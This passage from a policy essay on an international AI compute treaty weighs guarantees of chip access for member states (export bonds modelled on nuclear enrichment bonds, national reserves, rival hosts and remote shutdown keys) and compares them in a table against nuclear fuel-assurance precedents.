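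American membership would help only if the treaty covered exports. ITER's members kept the right to apply their own export controls, and a supplier of AI chips would probably ask for the same right. Some proposals would make export decisions collective. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a shared list of restricted countries, which would work like a licence from an international authority. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would have an international body set the rules but leave enforcement to individual countries. A supplier that also kept its own list could still refuse any country it chose.

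The "enrichment bond", used for nuclear fuel, is a better model. Britain proposed it in 2007, and the IAEA's board approved a version in March 2011. The supplier's government promises in advance to issue export licences for a buyer if the IAEA's director-general certifies that the buyer has met its non-proliferation duties. Under a similar chip bond, the United States could promise to license a pool's chips for ten years as long as inspectors certified the pool's members.

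Harvey notes that no court could punish a government for breaking an enrichment bond. But the government would be open to the charge that its decision was purely political, since the IAEA would already have certified the buyer. Congress can also override an earlier agreement with a later law, as it did in the Tarapur case. A chip bond would also remove the fastest penalty for a violator, unless the certificate lapsed as soon as inspectors found a breach.

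In June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build an AI supply chain among allies. Reiners reports that France had dropped its objections after receiving informal guarantees that the EU wouldn't have to copy American export controls, such as those on ASML's chipmaking machines. The EU's chief request was for access to American chips and models, but it got no comparable guarantee of that. By October, Reiners observed, American controls on frontier models had only tightened.

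The EU had ASML's machines to bargain with and still failed, so a group of smaller countries would probably do no better by asking. One reason is that a government that shares AI to gain influence may regard the other side's dependence as an advantage, as *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) suggests. Washington might still sign a bond as part of a larger treaty in return for something valuable, such as Chinese limits on training.

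### What each guarantee would stop

| Guarantee | Refusal or delay by the authority | Host-state order | Supplier's export controls | Remote shutdown | Cost to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of grounds | Partly, with deadlines and a panel | No | No | Only if the list governs the switch | Slower response to unforeseen dangers |
| High threshold, no veto | Stops exclusion but not delay | No | No | Yes, if the vote controls the keys | A bloc can shield a violator |
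| Notice and retrieval | Buys time for inference | Saves only files already copied | No | Saves files, not computing | A violator keeps its services and models longer |
| Rival hosts | No | Yes, for inference | Partly, if one site has another supplier | Only if the sites have separate keys | A host may shelter a violator |
| flexHEG | Protects work that is permanently allowed | No | No | Yes, if one state's licence is enough | One friendly state can keep a violator running |
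| National reserve | Yes, for inference | Yes | Only until the chips age | Yes, if it has no switch | A violator keeps its chips |
| Mutual supply pledges | Yes, for inference, if partners control their own chips | Yes, if partners are elsewhere | Partly, and partners risk penalties | Yes, if partners' chips still work | Help may reach a violator |
| Chip bond signed by the supplier | No | No | Yes, while the supplier honours it | Only if it covers the keys | The supplier gives up a fast penalty |

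The mid-sized country with the border dispute could get most of its protection from a reserve for its hospitals, copies of the models they use, and a chip bond. Its training runs would still depend on the pool, so the authority could impose a meaningful penalty by stopping the country from training new models without shutting down its services.

IAEA planners once outlined three layers of assurance for nuclear fuel: the ordinary market, then back-up promises from suppliers and governments, and finally a physical reserve. Countries can usually buy fuel on the market, which is probably why none has drawn on the fuel bank in Kazakhstan. A compute treaty that banned large private clusters would remove the market layer, so countries would depend entirely on promises and reserves from the first day.
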